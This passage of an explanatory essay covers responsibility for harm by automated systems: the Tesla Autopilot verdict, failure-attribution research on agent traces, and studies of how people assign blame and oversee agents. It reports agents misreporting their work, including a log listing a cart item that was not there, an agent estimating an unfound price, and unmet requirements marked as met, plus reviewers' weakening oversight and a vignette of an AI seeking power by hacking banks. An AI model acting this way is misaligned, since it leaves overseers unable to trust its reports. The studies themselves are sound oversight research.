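Tesla's strongest evidence was that McGee was pressing the accelerator. McGee also admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention, and that the car had stopped at that sign on earlier trips only because he braked. According to Tesla, its tests showed that none of the top-rated 2019 cars could have avoided the crash. Those tests are a fairly good response to the complaint about braking, but they are less relevant to the complaints about monitoring and road choice, which concern whether Autopilot should have been available to McGee at all that night.

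Tesla responded to those points by saying it followed industry practice. Only one 2019 model, the Cadillac CT6, limited its system to mapped roads, and only four cars monitored the driver with a camera. Tesla considered the Cadillac a poor comparison because it allowed hands-free driving. The plaintiffs saw it as evidence that a carmaker could at least block its system on unsuitable roads.

Tesla's marketing was important to the plaintiffs' case, but the car's data could not record it. The judge admitted general statements about Autopilot by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, because they could help show what an ordinary buyer would expect. Tesla replied that McGee had never heard or read them. That weakens any claim that Musk's words led McGee to reach for his phone, but it does not settle what ordinary buyers expected, which is the question under Florida's consumer-expectation test.

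### One-third of the fault and $243 million

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that it set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company's total, in millions of dollars, is:

`0.33 × 129 + 200 = 242.57`

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant, so he owes nothing under the verdict. The jury assigned Tesla one-third of the fault, but Tesla must pay about 74% of all the damages the jury set, because the fault percentages apply only to compensatory damages. Punitive damages depended on a finding of gross negligence, which the jury instructions defined, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), as conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard for people's lives, safety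 or rights.

The jury's 33% share for Tesla was a judgement about fault that could not have been calculated from the log. By Tesla's account, McGee controlled the car's speed for all of the last 20 seconds, so dividing fault by time at the controls would suggest a much smaller share for the company. The jurors also did not divide the 33% among the alleged defects, and Tesla argued that this alone required a new trial if the evidence for any one theory was insufficient. The verdict shows that a jury can hold the nearest human mostly responsible without making him a moral crumple zone who takes all the blame.

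The parties also disagreed about how to apply a pre-trial agreement that limited punitive damages to three times the compensation. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* explains that Tesla applied the limit to its own share of the compensation, which would reduce its bill to about $172 million. The plaintiffs applied it to the full $129 million, which would put the limit well above the $200 million in punitive damages that the jury awarded.

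Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial in February 2026. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial (Electrek (2026), *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*). The company then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed Tesla, warning that the verdict could discourage innovation (Kang (2026), *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The victims' side responded in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley (2026), *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was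 still asking the court to throw out the verdict, so the division of fault is not yet final.

### Which questions the data could answer

The car's data could show how fast McGee was going, whether he was pressing the accelerator, when the car alerted him and whether it had detected the Tahoe. The data could also help establish which parts of Autopilot were active, but only if combined with an explanation of how the software responded to the accelerator.

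To decide causation, the jury had to consider what McGee would have done if Autopilot had been unavailable on Card Sound Road. He might have left the phone on the floor, or he might have reached for it anyway. The plaintiffs relied on experts for this point, and Tesla called their opinions speculation. McGee's admission makes his inattention a but-for cause, but Autopilot's availability may have been another, because a system that refused to operate there might also have prevented the crash.

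To decide whether the design was defective, the jury needed evidence about other cars, industry standards and what ordinary buyers expected. The federal road safety regulator investigated many vehicles and, five years after the crash, found that Autopilot combined weak driver monitoring with permissive operation. To judge whether the warnings were adequate, the jury had to consider the manual and the screen messages as well as the alert times. To decide whether there was gross negligence, it needed evidence from company documents and witnesses about what Tesla knew of the danger.

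A record limited to the DSSAD's events would have helped the jury even less. If Autopilot had been a lane keeping system under Regulation No. 157, the record might have contained an activation, a deactivation when the driver pressed the accelerator with a hand on the wheel, and a collision. These entries would have supported Tesla's account and left out the type of road, the driver's undetected distraction and the Tahoe the car had detected. A short standard list of events can favour whichever side benefits from the last handover.

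### How far the comparison with software agents goes

A car has one driver's seat, and investigators can usually establish who was sitting in it, so the DSSAD doesn't need to record the driver's name. But a software agent may act on a developer's request, under an administrator's rule and with a colleague's approval. These people may never have been in the same session, and no single entry marks when control passed from one to another. A payment or deletion may also be authorized by a standing permission, which has no good equivalent in a system that a driver must activate on each trip.

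A motorway journey may include a handful of handovers, while a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in an afternoon, any of which might turn out to matter. In the Florida case, everyone knew when and where the harm occurred, and there was physical evidence besides the log, such as the damaged cars and the stop sign. People may not discover an agent's mistake until weeks later, when they may have little evidence except the logs.

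Regulation No. 157 also gives every manufacturer the same list of events to record and requires approval before sale. Makers of software agents have no agreed list, so Claude Code and Codex each define their own permission events.

Developers could still copy the practice of logging each request and fixing in advance what happens if nobody answers. In the invoice example, the agent would have paid at noon even if the clerk had never opened the summary. If it had needed an answer before paying, the log would have recorded that nobody responded, and the money would have stayed in the account. A rule for agents in general is harder to write because stopping is not always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished.

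## Finding the step that caused a failure

The Florida jury heard experts argue over little more than a minute of driving before it divided the fault. A firm can't hold a trial every time an agent fails, and the trace may contain hundreds of steps. Researchers are therefore building software to analyze a trace and identify the step that went wrong, a task they call failure attribution. Developers want it mainly for debugging, but people can easily mistake the result for a finding of blame, so it matters how the software reaches it.

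### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents share a task. Much of the later work uses it for comparison. A program called CaptainAgent assembled the teams in 126 of the logs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed.

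Three annotators labelled the logs with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step in a failed run whose correction would have turned failure into success:

`t* = the smallest t for which the run fails as recorded but succeeds with step t corrected`

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these logs. The agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking that included *Demon Slayer*. At step 16, another agent left that film out of the comparison, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The annotators chose step 16 as the step that caused the failure. The retrieval at step 12 was sound, and step 19 only repeated the mistake.

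*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) instead defines the decisive step as the one at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. In the invoice example, the decisive step under the first definition is at 08:53, when the agent changed the supplier's bank account, and under the second it is at noon, when the agent paid. People could have stopped the payment at any time that morning between the two steps.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a model to find the step:

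- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part again until one step is left.

Reading the whole log at once was the best method for identifying the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, while going step by step was best for identifying the step, at only 14.2%. Each figure is an average over four conditions (the two groups of logs, with and without the task's correct answer). Identifying the agent is easier because a log has far fewer agents than steps, and a model can identify the right agent but choose the wrong one of its steps.

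### Better scores on newer data

Deng and colleagues appear to have the highest scores since then, with a method published in October 2026. The method first links each step to the earlier steps whose content it used, much as a provenance graph does. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the links and uses a model to choose among the marked steps. The table shows the method's best results, and those of the 2025 methods when Deng and colleagues ran them with newer models.

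| Method | Dataset | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three methods, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Best of the same three methods, 2026 models | Who&When | 64.1% | 37.5% |
| DeFA | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The agent score in the last row covers only the 89 runs by teams of agents. Much of the increase between the last two rows comes from the change of dataset. Without DeFA, the same model, given the whole log at once, found the right step in 17.9% of the Who&When runs and 69.7% of the Who&When Pro runs.

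*Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, its developers replayed a successful run exactly up to a certain step, injected an error there and let the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a run only if the injected error turned success into failure. This gives the labels for the step that caused the failure a firmer basis than a reader's opinion, but an injected error may not resemble one that an agent makes by itself.

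Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that injecting errors into runs can leave obvious marks. In the 311 runs of one system that plays text games, the faulty step was almost always the last one with any written reasoning from the agent. A rule that picks that step, regardless of its content, was right 99.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right in 58.8% of the runs. Small models trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the accuracy of those trained models fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the accuracy of models without such training fell by at most 9.

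DeFA uses prompting rather than training on these labels, so this mark probably doesn't explain its 80.3%. Still, the 52.7% on Who&When is the better guide to a real investigation because the errors in those runs occurred naturally. In the AFTraj dataset, which has both natural and injected errors, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both.

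The software names the right step in only 52.7% of the runs, but it comes within three steps in 71.7%, which is close enough to show an investigator where to start reading. Researchers disagree about how much progress the field has made. *CoEvo-RSI* describes the task as nearly solved for the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro, while *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still calls the performance of prompted models poor.

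### Human steps in the datasets

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses three datasets, Who&When, CORRECT-Error and TraceElephant, in which every failed run has one decisive step and one responsible agent. The 18 kinds of error in Who&When Pro concern how agents perceive, reason, plan, act, verify and coordinate. Going by their published descriptions, none of these datasets labels a person's approval, choice of setting or failure to intervene as the decisive step.

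*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) began with 100 failed runs and dropped 12 in which the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. The cause in those 12 could have been a person, a broken tool or a badly written task. Excluding them was sensible for a study of agents, but an investigator would want to keep them, because software exposed only to the other 88 will always attribute a failure to an agent.

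In the invoice example, the definition would presumably identify the agent's change to the supplier register as the decisive step. If human steps were eligible, the decisive step might instead be the administrator's decision six weeks earlier to remove account numbers from the summary, because it came first. That depends on whether the clerk would have noticed the new number, which the definition gives no way to determine. The definition also ranks earlier decisions above later ones, so the purchasing officer's decision to ignore the alert could never be decisive if correcting any earlier step would have prevented the failure.

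### Changing one step and rerunning the rest

Counterfactual replay tests an annotator's prediction that correcting a step would have saved the run. The software restores the run to the point just before the step, changes the step and reruns everything after it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for this in its title, and *AgenTracer* uses replay and injected faults to label failed runs for training.

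In *CausalFlow* (2026), a model proposes several small corrections to a step, and the system reruns all the later steps with each of them. The step scores 1 if at least one correction leads to success and 0 otherwise. This rule is generous when the later steps are partly random. Suppose a task succeeds one time in five regardless of what happens at the step in question. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

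`1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67`

An irrelevant step would then count as a cause two times out of three. Repeating the original step just as often and comparing the success rates would reveal the mistake, but it would require more runs.

People usually try to remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the arithmetic. Special software made all 1,000 answers identical, but a replay on different hardware or a later software version can still differ.

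Irreversible actions are a harder obstacle, since rerunning a payment could send the money twice. Mahale proposes labeling every tool beforehand as safe or unsafe to repeat, and having the replay block unsafe calls and record that it did so. A stand-in could replace the tool instead, but somebody would then have to guess how the bank or the recipient would have responded. Databases and web pages may also have changed since the original run, in which case the rerun happens under different conditions.

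An investigator cannot rerun a person's decision at all. If she shows the clerk the fuller summary a month later, he will know why she is asking. Showing other clerks the summary would reveal how clerks tend to behave, but not what this one would have done.

### A test with known causes

Even with a perfect replay, an investigator must still decide what to do with the later steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples one step from the same model, generates the later steps again, and measures how much the average outcome changes. In September 2026, Mahale tested this measure on an artificial four-step run whose causes were known because Mahale had designed them.

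Each step produces a 0 or a 1. Steps 0 and 2 affect nothing else. Step 1 retrieves a piece of information, and step 3 is a tool call that produces the same value as step 1 nine times out of ten and the opposite value otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In the run Mahale analyses, both were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows how much that outcome changes on average when each step is redrawn.

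| Step | Role | Later steps decide afresh | Later steps keep their random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh decisions, the useless step 0 gets the same score as the decisive retrieval, because a replay from step 0 also redraws the retrieval and so includes its effect. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so more repetitions would not help.

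The remedy in the last column is to keep the random numbers that the later steps originally drew. The useless steps then score zero, but so does the retrieval in about one run in ten. In those runs the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval, so changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 moves the tool call from 0 to 1, and the average stays at one half. The retrieval affects the outcome by two routes that cancel out, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing.

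Redrawing also fails when a step always comes out the same way, because the new draw never differs from the old one. An agent that makes the same mistake every time would score zero for that mistake, however much harm it does.

Mahale then compared two rules for naming the responsible step. *Causal Agent Replay* picks the last step with a measurable effect, which was the tool call in all 60 runs. The other rule picks the step with the largest effect under the original random numbers, which was the retrieval in 52 of the 60. Mahale considers both answers defensible. The first rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, and the second finds whose action made the difference. A report that names "the cause" should therefore state which rule it used.

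All of this concerns a toy example. Mahale published a plan for an experiment to test whether ordinary logs point to the real causes in a working system, but had no suitable system to run it on. How often these errors occur in practice is unknown.

### Dividing the cause with the Shapley value

Changing one step at a time also misses combinations. Suppose harm occurs if the agent errs (A) and either the approval is missing (B) or the permissions are too broad (C), and all three were true. Neither restoring the approval alone nor narrowing the permissions alone would have prevented the harm, so B and C both fail the but-for test, just as the two managers' signatures did when the firm required only one.

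The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging. It imagines the contributors joining one after another and credits each with the difference it makes on joining. A contributor's share is its average credit over all possible orders:

`share of i = (1 / n!) × sum over all orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]`

Here `n` is the number of contributors, and `v` is 1 if a group is enough for the harm to occur and 0 if it isn't. With three contributors there are six orders. In each, the whole credit goes to whichever contributor completes the harm:

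| Order of joining | Harm needs A and either B or C | Harm needs all three |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | C |
| A, C, B | C | B |
| B, A, C | A | C |
| B, C, A | A | A |
| C, A, B | A | B |
| C, B, A | A | A |

In the first case, A completes the harm in four of the six orders, and B and C each complete it in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the harm needs all three, whoever joins last completes it. Each comes last in two orders, so each has a share of 1/3.

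*Causal Agent Replay* includes an estimator of this kind for the steps of a run. Ten steps can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the estimator uses a random sample of orders. It needs a separate replay for each group of steps it tests, so any doubts about replays also apply to the estimate.

### Causal shares and responsibility

It would be a mistake to read 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 as shares of responsibility, because these numbers also depend on how the system was built. In the first system, an action can do harm if either safeguard fails, whereas in the second both must fail. The agent makes the same error in both systems, and the people make the same omissions. Yet the agent's number falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the number for each human omission rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

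The shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the events. Suppose the permissions were too broad only because two settings were both wrong, and the analyst lists the settings separately. In the first case, the agent's share then drops from 2/3 to 7/12, and each setting gets 1/12. The reviewer's share, for the missing approval, rises by half, from 1/6 to 1/4, although the only change is in how the analyst listed somebody else's settings.

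The calculation leaves out duty, knowledge and power to act. The reviewer may have been on leave, with no duty to approve anything that day, or may have been at her desk and ignored the request. An administrator may have left the permissions broad by accident or after three warnings. A reviewer whose "reject" button did not stop the action had no power to prevent the harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) includes the rule "Assign responsibility only where control exists". These facts would change most people's judgement a great deal without changing the calculated shares.

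A causal share can still help with the engineering question of what to repair. In the first system, making the agent more reliable prevents the harm by itself, while tightening one safeguard achieves nothing unless the other is tightened too. The Florida jury's 67% for the driver had a different basis, since the jurors had heard what he knew and what Tesla could have done.

### What the person or agent could have known

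Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, try to put knowledge into the formula. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm in the actual run, minus the probability if that party's decisions were removed or neutralised. The contribution counts towards responsibility only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm:

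`responsibility ∝ causal contribution × (1 if foreseeable, 0 if not)`

Foreseeability is an objective test based on what a reasonably informed person in that role should have anticipated, so nobody can escape responsibility by keeping incomplete documentation or assessing safety inadequately. Any responsibility the formula leaves unassigned goes to institutions that had the authority and capacity to close the gap, for example through monitoring or certification, but did not.

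This is a clear improvement on a causal share alone, but it handles the example poorly. Correcting only the missing approval leaves the probability of harm at 1, and so does correcting only the broad permissions. If different people were responsible for the two, each has a contribution of zero and escapes responsibility, however foreseeable the harm was, which is the kind of evasion Hu and colleagues want to prevent. Using the Shapley value to measure contribution would fix this, though the foreseeability test would still treat a remote possibility and an obvious danger alike once both count as foreseeable. Hu and colleagues describe the contribution as a theoretical anchor that nobody can observe directly.

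A different approach comes from work on training agents. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, judge each action only by what the agent could see when it acted. In their example, a user asks for one item and wants to pay only by gift card:

| Step | What the agent does | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the wrong item | New error |
| 2 | Checks the stock of that item before the mismatch is visible | Inherited consequence |
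| 3 | Keeps using the item after the mismatch is visible | Missed correction |
| 4 | Restores the right item | Successful correction |
| 5 | Pays by credit card | New error |

A judging model first reads the whole run to find actions worth examining. It then assesses up to eight of them separately, seeing only the record up to that point each time. Knowing how the run ended can therefore affect which actions it examines, but not how it assesses them. Steps 1 and 3 share the penalty for the wrong item equally, which Diao and colleagues call a neutral convention because a single run can't show how much each decision contributed.

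Agents trained with their method scored highest on five of six benchmarks at each of two model sizes. This shows that the judgements are useful for training, but not that they are fair. The researchers did not apply them to people.

The categories would still suit a decision timeline. In the invoice example, the purchasing officer opened an alert about the changed account and did nothing, which is a missed correction. The clerk saw a summary without an account number, so under Diao and colleagues' standard his click only carried forward an earlier error. Hu and colleagues would also count information a party could reasonably be expected to have, so the invoice he left unopened might still count against him under their standard.

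## How jurors and users read the record

Software can evaluate each step of a run using only the information available at that point, but a customer, manager or juror who reads a timeline usually knows from the start that something went wrong. Researchers have tested what such readers conclude in two kinds of experiment. In one, people read a short story, or vignette, in which a person and an AI system contribute to some harm, and the researchers vary what each did. In the other, people read an agent's trace and try to tell whether its answer is right.

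### A radiologist who missed a brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the first of two studies on radiologists in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist. In one vignette, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, he missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

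The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met his duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article from a radiology news site, gives the results for the 652 people in the brain study and the 682 in the chest study:

| What the vignette says about AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, chest cancer |
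|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the story, but the share of participants who sided with the patient was 17 percentage points higher when AI had flagged the bleed than when the story did not mention AI. This difference may be reasonable, since a radiologist who has been warned has more reason to look again. But how much a warning should count depends on how often such warnings are wrong, and participants took this into account when they were told. In the brain study, giving them the false-alarm rate lowered support for the patient by 24 points.

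The researchers suggest that reminding people that AI is imperfect makes them more forgiving of human error. A simpler explanation is that disagreeing with a program is more reasonable when its flags are wrong half the time, and that a bleed missed by a usually reliable program was probably hard to see. Error rates made less difference in the cancer study. The researchers think this may be because participants saw the illness and its outcome differently.

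If half of the bank-detail alerts in the invoice example had been false alarms, a timeline that showed this would probably make the purchasing officer look less careless for ignoring her alert.

### One reading or two

Penn State's follow-up, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, was published in Nature Health in March 2026. Its 282 participants each read one of two versions of the brain case. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after AI had flagged it. In the other, he read it before he had the AI result and again afterwards. The injury, the AI flag and his conclusion that there was no bleeding were the same in both versions.

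Nearly 75% of participants who judged the radiologist who read the scan once thought he had failed in his duty of care, compared with 53% of those who judged the one who read it twice. The university describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, though the rounded percentages give about 42%. If the groups were of similar size, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points.

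Participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for the extra care, or for forming his own view before he saw the AI result, although missing the same bleed twice could have made him look worse. The study cannot separate these explanations because the second version changed both the number of readings and their order. A third version, with two readings after the flag, would have helped to distinguish them.

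The 53% is close to the 56.3% in the no-AI version of the first study, which used the same hypothetical case. This suggests that reading the scan twice removed most of the extra blame for overruling the AI, although the figures come from separate samples. AJMC (2026), a healthcare news site, notes that the effect of a double reading is unknown when the AI also misses the abnormality.

A log that combined both readings into one entry, "scan reviewed, no bleeding found", would omit the information that made the difference here. Firms could also exploit the result by adding a quick first reading for show. Recording how long each reading took would help expose this, but the published descriptions of the vignettes do not mention reading times.

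Choices that look good to jurors may take more time or be bad for patients. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer and that each practice must weigh the time against the legal risk. According to Penn State, Baird warns that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, because if they are wrong, a patient's lawyers can use the disagreement against them. Patients then go through unnecessary follow-up tests.

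### Approving or overriding the AI

In the missed bleed case, a person overruled an AI system that was right. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) used a case in which neither choice was clearly right. A cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7.

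These are the average ratings from 1,202 American adults, arranged by the dose the patient received:

| Dose given | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For the same dose and the same harm, the rating was 0.42 points lower if the physician had overridden the AI. The difference is small, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale. Under rules set in advance, the researchers also excluded almost half of the American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks. But the pattern partly held for experts too. In Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, 248 physicians rated the decision lower when the AI advised the standard dose and the physician rejected that advice (5.31) than when the physician accepted it (6.03).

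Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, tested how responsible people hold a human reviewer who approves a wrong AI recommendation. Three groups of 100 people read about a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when AI had only organised documents, 4.44 when AI wrote a recommendation that the reviewer could check and change, and 3.87 when the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the recommendation.

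This result goes against the moral crumple zone, since participants blamed the nearest human less as that person's control shrank. The evidence is weak, however. The three stories changed the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the chance to intervene at once, and Liu and Li's surviving records do not show why they dropped 18 candidates. Participants also rated only the reviewer and the AI, so they could not blame a manager who had reduced the reviewer's job to a formality, although that manager might deserve much of the responsibility.

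None of these experiments involves someone who watches an agent go wrong and fails to stop it. The radiologist comes closest, but he considered the warning and disagreed with it. People might react quite differently to someone who never opened an alert, or who opened it and forgot about it.

### The wording of an instruction

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied what a user had asked for. In every version an AI system made money by hacking bank accounts. Between 50 and 60 people read each version and rated the blame on a scale from 0 to 100:

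| What the user asked for | What the AI decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | Nothing important | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Make money | To hack bank accounts | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither | To seek power, and to hack banks for money | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Changing a few words in the instruction reversed who got more of the blame. By default, a Claude Code log omits the text of prompts, so the first two versions would look the same in it. The unpublished instruction to Kiro could similarly affect how people see Amazon's engineer.

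Participants blamed the user about equally in the last two versions, although the user had set the goal in only one of them. They may have expected anyone who runs such a system to monitor it. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the system's developer to the story. Participants then rated the user as less of a cause, while their ratings of the AI stayed about the same. Choosing which people to include in a timeline can therefore influence how much blame the others get.

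### Blame that an AI system cannot bear

An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay compensation, so a court has to divide the fault among people and companies. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how people reassign the fault they would give to the AI. They taught 199 Americans simplified legal tests for care, causation and foreseeability. Each participant then divided the fault in two of four stories among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

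In the first round, 36% of the participants whose answers passed the checks blamed the AI in at least one story. One of them gave it 65% for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first". Three others began with identical divisions in a story about a leaked manuscript but then revised them differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
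| Participant who moved the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant who scaled up the other shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant who moved blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $90,000 from the first of these participants and $75,000 from the last. In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI (73%), the victim or user received noticeably more blame than before. The figure is 27% if scaling up everyone's share counts as neutral. Nguyen and colleagues told every participant about the rule, so they had no comparison group for measuring how much answers drift when people simply divide the fault twice.

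In the last round, some participants also learned of rules under which a small change in fault could leave the victim with no compensation or make one defendant liable for nearly everything. They rarely moved their answers across such a threshold. Those who did gave reasons other than the rules, so people's explanations of their verdicts may be incomplete.

The invoice timeline lists the agent as an actor in three rows. A reader might give the agent much of the blame, then shift that blame to the clerk on learning that only people and companies can be held responsible for the loss. If the timeline also named the agent's supplier and the person who set its permissions beside those rows, the reader would at least have others to consider.

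### Hindsight and legal fault

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee once one knows it happened. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says that even lay jurors can see an abnormality once someone has pointed it out, and are then hard to convince that a trained radiologist could reasonably have missed it. A timeline can have the same effect by putting the one important warning in its own row.

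The vignette studies cannot measure this bias because all their participants knew about the harm. In the brain study, 56.3% sided with the patient even when the radiologist used no AI, but some of them might have accepted the radiologist's work if they had not known about the bleed. To find out how many, the researchers would have to give another group the same account without the outcome.

Perceived fault also differs from legal fault. Participants in these studies read a short text in which the facts were undisputed, and each answered alone, without the opposing experts that the Florida jury heard. The radiology studies asked only about the duty of care, but a real patient must also show that the missed finding caused the injury. The studies are better evidence of how a detail changes people's judgements than of how many cases patients would win. They could still matter outside court, because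 most malpractice claims settle and lawyers negotiate partly on what they expect a jury to think.

### Finding errors in an agent's trace

People who check an agent's work have to find the mistake themselves, whereas readers of a vignette already know who made it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking, run mostly by Microsoft researchers. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, an interface for a web-browsing agent. It shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

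In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Among finished attempts, they and the agent got the wrong result in one of nine online pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the log.

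For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of finished runs and asked participants whether the agent's answer was right:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. Participants judged 39% of the wrong answers correctly.
- A short text explained the answer, with links to screenshots. Participants judged 52% of the wrong answers correctly.
- A specification listed what a right answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed. Participants judged 65% of the wrong answers correctly.

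The specification also took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for each of the others. Each design had its own tasks, which may explain some of the differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is a problem for decision timelines, which present the process step by step, because a sensible sequence can contain a badly executed step.

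The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that linked the specification to highlighted passages and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers, two of them wrong, with each display. The counts below are calculated from the published averages, and the confidence scale runs from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
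| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they didn't find more of them. The slightly higher score came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected when using the ordinary trace. Participants also became more confident about the wrong answers they accepted, and their low confidence was no longer a useful sign that an accepted answer might be wrong, as it had been with the ordinary trace.

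With so few participants, most of these differences could be due to chance. Of the 95% intervals that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for these effects, only the one for the rise in confidence about wrong answers excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. They suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this rise. The researchers had prepared the display by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

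People probably check answers less thoroughly in everyday use than the study's participants did. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves to check the answer, though several said they would not bother in ordinary life. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking, and a small study in which four engineers became less attentive as a task went on. Anthropic's testers likewise rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

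### Preparing a timeline for its readers

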